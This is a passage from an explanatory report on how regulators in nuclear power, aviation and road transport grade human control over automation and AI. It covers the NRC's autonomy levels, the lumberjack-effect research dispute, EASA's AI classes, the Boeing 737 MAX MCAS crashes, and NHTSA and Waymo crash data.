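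These levels measure possible effects on safety as well as autonomy. Levels 1 and 2 differ partly in whether the AI could affect safety, which is supposed to be the chart's other axis, and levels 3 and 4 also require a possible effect on safety. Taken literally, these definitions leave region 2 empty. AI that runs the visitor centre's heating by itself would be at level 1, as "business process automation" with no effect on safety, and level 1 belongs in the left half. The overlap would also distort any comparison with accident records. If level 3 systems caused more serious accidents than level 1 systems, that would be partly true by definition.

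Companies noticed some of these problems while the plan was still a draft. NRC's *Fiscal Years 2023-2027 Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix* records their comments and the agency's answers. Bradley Fox of NuclearN.ai, which already had a product running at what he considered level 1, objected to the word "could" because he thought someone could argue that many ordinary plant systems, even search algorithms, could affect safety. The NRC agreed that clear guidance would help but could not yet specify which uses would need approval. It added that the levels might change. Ross Moore of the reactor company Oklo pointed out that a machine can run without people and without any AI, so level 4 seemed to mix autonomy with AI. The NRC replied that level 4 covers only AI, and that fixed-rule systems such as reactor protection count as automation.

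That answer is consistent, but it makes a plant's level a poor guide to how much its operators control. A station with no AI and a fully automatic protection system is at level 0. If it adds an AI that recommends pump settings to an operator, it rises to level 2, even though the operator's control over everything except the pumps is unchanged.

Ian Davis of X-energy, another reactor company, said that AI might reduce the number of events that operators cause, so the agency would have to evaluate the trustworthiness of both the human and the AI. The levels rank systems by how little they rely on people, without comparing how trustworthy the people and the AI are.

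### Regulatory work since the chart

In October 2024, a month after the joint paper, the NRC published a review of its own rules that it had begun in June 2023. According to an NRC page dated November 2026, staff examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. They found the framework generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors among the gaps. In radiation protection, the guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks, which leaves the position of an AI adviser unclear.

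The NRC discussed the gaps at a public workshop on September 24, 2025, and published a new plan, the *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, five days later. The plan covers the agency's own use of AI, so it does not develop the autonomy levels for plants. Another workshop on September 15, 2026 covered the agency's own uses and, according to the NRC, progress on technical and regulatory questions about AI across the nuclear sector.

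The NRC is also working with its French counterpart, ASNR, and the German safety organisation GRS on using language-processing software in nuclear oversight. In the American part of the project, the software classifies and analyses the written accounts in event reports, while experts still make the judgments. Such software could eventually help show whether AI contributes to incidents, provided that report writers record which AI system was in use and what the operator did with its output.

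### The lumberjack effect

The chart's horizontal axis is a useful measure of risk only if people's ability to catch errors changes along it. The main evidence that it does is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, which pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over a later one of the task's four stages, which run from gathering information to carrying out the action.

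With more automation, people performed the task better while the automation worked, but worse when it failed and they had to take over. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The researchers measured the pattern with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is +1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages were:

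| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These numbers measure how consistent the pattern was, not its size. The researchers ranked two conditions differently whenever the difference was statistically significant, so a one-second delay and a one-minute delay could produce the same tau. They counted any other difference as a tie, even if the experiment was too small to detect it.

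The trade-off was strongest in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. However, the results for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own research group.

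If the finding is right, the regulators' chart may draw its dividing line in the wrong place. The chart separates AI that recommends an action from AI that takes one, but in the meta-analysis the important step comes earlier, when the machine starts to suggest what to do. Region 3 depends on somebody noticing the AI's mistakes. It could include both an AI that shows an operator a rising temperature and an AI that recommends closing a valve, but the operator may be much worse at noticing the second one's mistakes.

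Despite the lumberjack effect, more automation can be safer overall if it rarely fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the aid works, operators make four serious errors per 1,000 tasks if it only displays information and two if it recommends actions. When the aid fails, they get the task wrong 20 percent of the time with the information aid and 50 percent with the recommending aid. The recommending aid is then safer overall if it fails less than about once in 150 tasks, and more dangerous if it fails more often. The regulators say nobody knows how to calculate that failure rate for AI.

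### Licensed operators in full-scale simulators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the meta-analysis applies to control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Those four gave little support for a general rule. With more automation, airline pilots did better at routine work, while military staff did worse at routine work on a task outside their expertise. The third experiment, also with military staff, found no significant effect. Neither did the fourth, with air traffic controllers, which also measured performance after a breakdown.

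Jamieson and Skraaning had better material from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme that runs a nuclear control-room simulator in Norway. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four earlier studies, three of which are relevant to human performance.

In the most automated experiment, from 2009, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent of reactor power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. They had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant. The researchers used performance scores, interviews, video and a button that an observing expert pressed to identify moments when operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators were keeping track of events. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the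 expected loss of performance had not occurred.

This study could not show what effect the level of automation had, because it did not include a comparison with a less automated plant. The other two studies made proper comparisons, and both concerned computerised procedures. Nuclear operators follow written procedures for most tasks, and software can display the steps, check whether the conditions for each step are met, or carry the steps out.

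The first comparison, at a simulator of the French electricity company EDF, found that people did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures (p < 0.014). Automation had no significant effect on performance after a failure, on situation awareness or on workload. This is weak evidence about control rooms because the participants worked alone instead of in crews and were free to ignore the procedure system. It is also unclear who they were, since one slide describes them as mostly engineers and another as licensed operators.

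The second comparison started the dispute. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports on eight licensed crews at the Halden simulator who worked with manual procedures and with three degrees of automation. In each scenario, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. The right response was to close a second valve in the same line. Later in the scenario, a disturbance and then a reactor trip required the relief system again, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve faced the same problem in more demanding conditions.

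More automation did not significantly change the crews' response time, task performance or perceived workload. Their situation awareness improved, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it would decline.

Jamieson and Skraaning give the size of that increase as a partial eta squared of 0.30. This statistic is the share of the variation in scores associated with the level of automation, after excluding variation from other known sources. However, the figure comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The test for any difference among the four conditions, F(3,63) = 2.68, implies a partial eta squared of only about 0.11, and its p-value was borderline at 0.05.

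However, operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more trouble from being out of the loop when there was more automation. Both effects were larger than the improvement in awareness, with partial eta squared values of 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for being out of the loop on the test for any difference.

### The dispute over the stuck valve

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested a failure of the valve, not of the procedure system helping the crew. That system never recommended a wrong step or hid a problem. A working aid should help people deal with a broken valve, and a more capable aid might help them more.

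This is probably the most important of their objections, though it is less clear-cut than it sounds. Because the valve was stuck, the conditions for the next step were not met, and the automated procedure could not continue. For the crew, the automation had stopped being useful, even if the software was working as intended. Many real failures are like this. But the experiment included only an aid that stops, which is much easier to notice than one that continues with bad advice.

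Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator could know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A crew that had been confused for ten minutes might also have worked everything out by the end of the scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning had a practical reason to wait until then, since stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disturbs the work. Even so, these limits make the rise in awareness weak evidence that the operators were following the plant more closely at the moment of failure.

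Eight crews is also a small sample. In a simple comparison of two conditions, it gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. They also added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation raised the statistical power to 94 percent. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The added data make a large effect less likely, but they do not address the objection that the aid never gave wrong advice, because they come from the same kind of failure and cannot show how crews respond to another kind.

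Wickens and colleagues make a stronger case that the question is open than that the lumberjack effect is a general rule. Their meta-analysis included hardly any professionals, which they accept was a drawback. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that designers should not assume a result from students will hold for a trained crew. But they dismissed the operators' own reports of difficulty rather quickly, given that these were among the strongest effects in the experiment.

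### Why students and operators might differ

Expertise could explain the difference. A student who has practised a laboratory task for an hour knows little about it beyond what the automation shows. A licensed operator has years of training, including practice in handling failures, and works with colleagues who may notice what the operator misses.

The complexity of the task could also make the automation's errors easier or harder to catch. An operator in a control room who doubts one reading can compare it with other instruments, while in a simple laboratory task the aid may be the only source of information. But a real plant also gives the operator more to attend to, which may make an error by the automation harder to find.

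Existing experiments mostly vary expertise and complexity together, with students doing simple tasks and professionals doing complex ones, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Researchers could do so at the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, which collects data on nuclear tasks from both novices and people with operating experience, including formerly licensed operators. They could give both groups the same simple and complex tasks, with an aid that sometimes gives wrong answers with high confidence. If the experienced group caught the errors on both kinds of task and the novices on neither, expertise would be a better explanation than complexity.

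The results for professionals may also depend on the kind of machine. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of their current equipment and easily see when a circuit is not working as expected, but cannot do this with a neural network. The crews at Halden used procedure software that followed written steps, so their success with it is weak evidence of how they would handle an AI whose reasoning they could not reconstruct. The regulators expect that some operators would distrust such a system and second-guess it, while others would trust it completely and stop being an effective backup. Either reaction could occur at the same autonomy level.

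### Assigning a level to real work

All of these experiments depend on being able to tell which of two systems is more automated. This is easy when the researchers build both versions, but the oldest of the four Halden studies, from 1998, suggests that it is much harder for realistic work.

Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios for a simulated plant and classified each as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from technical records. They counted the automatic devices active in each scenario, such as controllers, protections and programs that switch groups of components on or off. They also measured how long each device was active, and how often and for how long operators did the work by hand instead.

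The order of the scenarios depended on how the researchers combined these numbers. An index based on the number of devices ranked them differently from one based on time. No index matched the experts' classification, and the researchers could justify almost any level for a scenario by choosing the right index. For example, 20 devices might each act for a few seconds in one scenario, while a single controller runs for an hour in another. The first scenario has more automation by count and the second has more by duration, and neither measure is obviously wrong.

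Some industries have reached a similar conclusion from experience. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately or together, so the combinations could not be ranked on a single scale. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the appropriate combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

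This is another reason to grade one function at a time. Three assessors would probably agree that an AI is at the NRC's level 2 if it recommends a pump setting for an operator to enter, but they would probably disagree about the level of the whole control room.

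## Aviation: the European AI levels and the Boeing 737 MAX

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades each AI application separately. An airliner could carry one AI system that suggests radio frequencies to the pilots and another that steers the aircraft along the taxiway, each with its own grade. The grade depends on who decides, who acts and whether a person can override the AI.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that the ability to override a system does not always prevent an accident. The pilots could override MCAS, the software that was pushing the nose down, but 346 people still died. MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, because it followed a fixed rule that engineers wrote. The case is still relevant to AI because Boeing's risk assessment relied on people to correct the machine, as many assessments of AI do.

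### Six classes in three levels

EASA set out its classes in March 2024, in the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning (AI that learns from data). EASA intended the paper as guidance until formal rules exist. In paraphrase, the classes are:

| Class | Name | Who has authority | Can a person override the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The person decides and acts, using information from the AI | The AI takes no action that would need overriding |
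| 1B | Cognitive assistance | The person decides and acts, after the AI has helped with the choice | The AI takes no action that would need overriding |
| 2A | Cooperation | The AI carries out tasks under the person's direction | Yes, at any time |
| 2B | Collaboration | The AI and the person pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go | Yes, at any time |
| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded | The AI decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely | Yes, but from a distance |
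| 3B | Advanced automation, unsupervised | The AI decides and acts alone | No |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) also lists a level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.

For every class, developers must fully assess safety, information security and ethics. They must also provide "learning assurance", evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model works on new data. Ordinary software tests cannot provide this evidence. One common measure is the share of a program that the tests exercise, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise every neuron in a network and so score 100 percent.

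Level 2 adds duties about how the person and the AI work as a team. EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2 because the user remains responsible for the operation. At Level 3 the AI has full authority, so regulators have to settle who is accountable for what it does. The 2024 paper left the duties for Level 3 to a later issue.

### Advice to air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and a "conflict" is a predicted breach of that distance. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists finding and resolving conflicts among the possible uses of AI in aviation.

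A hypothetical tool that only highlights two converging aircraft on a controller's screen belongs in class 1A. If it also recommends that one of them descend 1,000 feet, and the controller gives the instruction by radio, it belongs in class 1B. If its designers then add a button that sends the recommended instruction to the cockpit as a text message, the controller still makes every decision, but the tool moves to Level 2, probably to class 2A, because it now carries out the action.

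A more important small change would be to have the tool send the message after 15 seconds unless the controller cancels it. This would move the controller from in the loop to on the loop, but the tool could remain at Level 2 because the controller would still have oversight and an override. The level may therefore stay the same when the controller's approval is no longer necessary, even though adding a convenient button raises it.

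The line between levels 1A and 1B is more useful because it separates showing information from recommending an action, and the lumberjack effect appeared strongest when automation moved from the first to the second.

### Class and criticality

EASA combines the class with an assurance level, which reflects how critical the function is, because the class does not describe how bad a failure would be. For aircraft equipment, the levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Air traffic software has a similar scale on which 1 is the most critical. Broadly, the class determines which duties apply, and the assurance level determines how rigorously developers must meet them.

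The assurance level can also rule out an application. Because there is little experience with machine learning in service, EASA initially accepts models trained on labelled examples only below the top two levels of either scale. It accepts models trained on unlabelled data only at level D or the equivalent. The conflict tool could therefore be unacceptable even in a low class such as 1B, because bad advice could lead to a collision.

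Human control can influence both grades. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a neural network from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The network has the low assurance level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. That seems reasonable for cruising altitudes, since the pilot has plenty of time to reject a poor suggestion and accepting one usually just wastes fuel.

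The same argument would be riskier for conflict advice. If assessors assume that controllers will catch bad advice, they may give the tool a low assurance level as well as a low class. If busy controllers approve whatever the tool recommends, both will be too lenient because both rest on the same mistaken assumption. EASA does forbid developers from using a machine-learning component's place in a larger system as a reason to lower its assurance level, but this rule does not test the assumptions about people used to set the original level.

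### The 2025 proposal on AI trustworthiness

On November 10, 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and hopes to extend the framework to areas of aviation that the Act does not cover.

The draft keeps the main ideas of the concept paper. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies AI by level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. The draft initially limits how critical an AI system's function can be. It also prohibits AI from learning in operation, so developers must retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change.

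The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Its position is hard to reconcile with Level 2, at which EASA foresees giving the AI some authority.

The draft was not yet law in late 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the specifications to each part of aviation. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still described the first notice as a proposal and did not list a second one among its recent work. In June, EASA had also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which covers Level 3, including operations with no human user present. It took comments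 on that issue until August 12 (EASA, 2026).

The September paper covers actual human control more fully than the classes do. EASA warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also wants assurance effort to match the degree of reliance on the AI, a measure close to depth of adoption. For example, a tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output.

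### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose further up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, describes the rule MCAS followed. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

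Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on the control wheel. However, if the reading stayed high, as it could with a faulty sensor, MCAS moved the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches, so the most natural form of override was only temporary. To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to disconnect the electric motor with two separate cutout switches. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

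### Immediate action as an assumption

Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major", meaning that it could reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The two higher ratings were "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator, and kept the rating.

The rating relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. US certification guidance supported the assumption of immediate action. The NTSB report does not specify the assumed response time in seconds.

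This requires pilots to be more reliable than it may seem. Under the usual certification guidance for large aircraft, a "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. Suppose a fault occurs as often as the major rating allows, and the aircraft crashes whenever the pilots fail to control it. To stay within the catastrophic limit, the pilots can fail in no more than one of every 10,000 such faults.

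An average reaction time cannot establish this. If most crews respond in five seconds but one in 100 becomes confused and responds too late, the average still looks good, while the failure rate is 100 times too high. Boeing had in effect assumed that c, the chance that people catch an error in time in the formula from the first section, was very close to 1. A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that no methods existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019, the investigators thought that better methods probably existed by then, but certification did not require them.

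Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test left out most of what would confuse them. Engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose dropping. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In a real aircraft, a false reading from that sensor also produced airspeed and altitude warnings and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall.

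### Three flights with a faulty reading

Three crews are known to have faced this combination before regulators grounded the aircraft. The first was flying for the Indonesian airline Lion Air in October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. After several automatic stabiliser movements, the crew noticed the pattern and the captain used the cutout switches. When he switched the system back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

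On October 29, a different crew flew the same aircraft, with the same fault, as Lion Air flight 610. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered this, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, and all 189 people on board died.

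Even a crew that responds every time can lose control in this way. As an illustration, if pilots reverse 90 percent of each movement, the stabiliser is two full movements out of position after 20 rounds. A crew that can counter one movement may therefore be unable to counter a long series of them.

The third crew flew Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after that movement ended, the captain began to counter it, but he reversed only part of it. He fully countered a second movement, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them.

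This stopped MCAS but did not bring the stabiliser back, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder shows two brief uses of the electric switches, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated five seconds later and the aircraft began to dive. All 157 people on board died.

### What the risk rating left out

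Investigators in both countries rejected Boeing's assumption. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the crew that landed safely. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reported that Indonesia's accident investigators told the victims' families that the assumptions followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". Other manufacturers could have made the same mistake by following the same guidance, so the NTSB asked the FAA to have them recheck their aircraft too.

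Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction times was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. The Indonesian report also found failures in US certification and a series of errors by Lion Air's pilots and mechanics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A correctly working sensor would have prevented the crash regardless of what Boeing assumed.

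On paper, though, human control was high, because the pilots were on the loop and had switches that could stop or reverse MCAS at any moment. If MCAS had been AI, that override would have pointed towards EASA's Level 2. A major rating would usually have led to assurance level C, which is within EASA's initial limit for models trained on labelled examples. Neither grade would have reflected that the pilots had five seconds between movements, that their manuals did not explain MCAS, or that other alarms were distracting them. These conditions left two of the three crews with only nominal control, even though the override worked mechanically.

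Better information alone did not prevent a second crash. On November 7, 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA revised the flight manual to describe the effects of a false reading and to tell pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. In the Ethiopian crash four months later, the crew seem to have found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was hard to control.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS dealt more directly with the demands on pilots. Boeing announced that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than pilots could counteract with the control column. The old and new versions would get the same grade on a scale that records only whether pilots can override MCAS.

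### Automation and the fall in airline deaths

The 737 MAX is not typical of automation in aviation. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that about one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, compared with one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. Cockpits became much more automated over those decades. Automation probably prevented many accidents, since the 2002 study by the FAA and industry still found that human performance was the dominant factor in accidents.

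Automation's share of the improvement is much less clear, because engines, weather forecasts, radar, pilot training and incident reporting also improved. The European Cockpit Association credits aviation's safety to its human-centred model, but the overall trend cannot show whether pilots or automation contributed more. A better test would compare more and less automated aircraft flown in the same years by similar airlines on similar routes. That comparison would still mostly measure conventional automation, so it would be weak evidence about AI that learns from data.

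A worldwide average can also hide a flaw in a single design. Every 737 MAX in service had the same version of MCAS, an example of concentration, and two of the planes crashed within five months. Yet Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that the worldwide risk per boarding was still lower in 2018–2022 than in the decade before.

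## Road vehicles: automation levels and crash data

Road traffic produces far more accidents than nuclear power or aviation, so it should be the easiest place to test whether a grade of human control predicts harm. The industry also has a common set of grades, the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually known as J3016. Since 2021, companies in the US have had to report certain crashes in which a system at level 2 or above was in use. However, the reports do not include miles driven, and the levels describe what a driver is supposed to do, which may differ from what the driver does.

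### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines levels of driving automation by whether a person or the system does each driving task while the system is on. The tasks are steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, and acting as the fallback if the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, such as a certain area or type of weather.

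| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
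| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

The automation level applies to a feature, not the whole car. One car could have cruise control at level 1, highway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only for a moment. A car with excellent emergency braking can therefore be at level 0, even if the braking prevents more crashes than a level 2 feature would.

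Levels 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both the car may be steering itself along a freeway with a person in the driver's seat. Suppose the system fails to detect a mattress in the lane. At level 2, the driver is responsible for seeing it and braking. At level 3, the person may be reading email and has no duty to watch the road. They only have to respond if the system alerts them to take over or if something in the car obviously breaks. Level 3 therefore depends on the system detecting when it is reaching its limits early enough to give the person time to respond.

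The SAE International level numbers are names for different divisions of roles, and SAE states that level 4 is not "better" than level 3 or level 2. The numbers do not measure how well those roles are performed. The manufacturer assigns a level according to how it intends the feature to work, and no set of tests can conclusively verify that level.

A vehicle's automation level does not depend on how closely people actually supervise it. A driver who ignores the road in a level 2 car still counts as its supervisor, and a person who falls asleep in a level 3 car still counts as its fallback. A level 4 prototype stays at level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it constantly. Engineers need a label that stays fixed in these cases, but this means the level cannot distinguish real human control from nominal control.

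### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports under a Standing General Order issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency names (106 in May 2026), not to individual drivers.

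A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A crash can therefore count even if the driver switched the system off 20 seconds earlier. The other thresholds depend on the level:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
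| A vehicle towed away | No report on this ground | Report within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report on this ground | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | No report on this ground | Report by the 15th of the next month |

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 3,704 crashes a year at level 2 and 5,425 at levels 3 to 5. The higher total at levels 3 to 5 is due to a broader reporting rule and does not show that crashes rise as human control falls. About 2,615 of those reports concern minor crashes that would not be reportable at level 2. Without them, levels 3 to 5 have about 2,810 crashes, fewer than level 2, and some of the remaining crashes are reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. These totals are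 also not adjusted for how far the vehicles drove.

### Why raw counts cannot be compared

The number of reports also depends on whether companies find out about crashes. According to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, many level 2 cars have a limited ability to record a crash or transmit the details. Most level 2 cars are privately owned, so the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Driverless cars usually have more sensors and better data connections, which makes their crashes easier to report.

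Two hypothetical carmakers sell cars with level 2 systems. Company A's cars drive a billion miles and have 100 serious crashes, and the company learns of 90 through the cars' data connections. Company B's cars drive 100 million miles and have 50 serious crashes, but the company learns of only 10. Company A reports nine times as many crashes as company B, although its true crash rate is a fifth of company B's. Dividing by mileage would only partly correct this. The reported rates would be 9 crashes per 100 million miles for company A and 10 for company B, so the companies would look almost equally safe.

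Drivers also tend to use level 2 systems on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. If a carmaker compared its level 2 crash rate with the rate for all driving, it could attribute to the system a difference caused by the type of road.

The crash data do not reliably show a vehicle's automation level. Companies have sometimes reported level 2 systems as automated driving systems (levels 3 to 5), or the reverse. For a system in levels 3 to 5, NHTSA may have to ask for the specific level in a follow-up investigation.

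When NHTSA sought comments on the order in 2026, several organisations asked for changes, but the agency kept it as it was. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and thinks that collecting total mileage would change its focus and add to the burden on companies. That is reasonable for finding defects, since a single report of a car steering into a barrier can justify an investigation. But without total mileage from the order, researchers depend on companies that choose to publish their own. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator in the US that does, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

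### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo runs level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and counted 271.3 million miles driven this way through June 2026. Its analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

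Researchers calculate the expected number by estimating how often human drivers crash per mile in the same places, then multiplying by the miles Waymo drove. They usually start with police records, which do not include every crash, so Waymo's researchers have added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. The result depends on how accurate that estimate is, and critics can reasonably object that Waymo is assessing its own product.

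*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), left the human total as it was and instead removed the Waymo crashes that people would not normally report. The study began with 1,692 federal records for all level 4 companies from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates reduced these to 977 incidents. The study then excluded those that were not really crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had too little information, which left 736.

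The researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate, 1.28 crashes per million miles, is 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent lower).

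Without this judgement, all 372 driverless Waymo crashes among the 736 would count, giving a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate in police records. That comparison would be unfair, since people fail to report about half of their crashes. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if 203 of its crashes were of the kind normally reported to the police, over three times as many as the researchers judged reportable.

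Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the records and concluded that their method probably overstated how many level 4 crashes would be reported to the police. Their percentages do not clearly support this, because they imply that the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers judged reportable. Still, raising Waymo's total in the same proportion would only reduce its advantage from 68 to about 64 percent.

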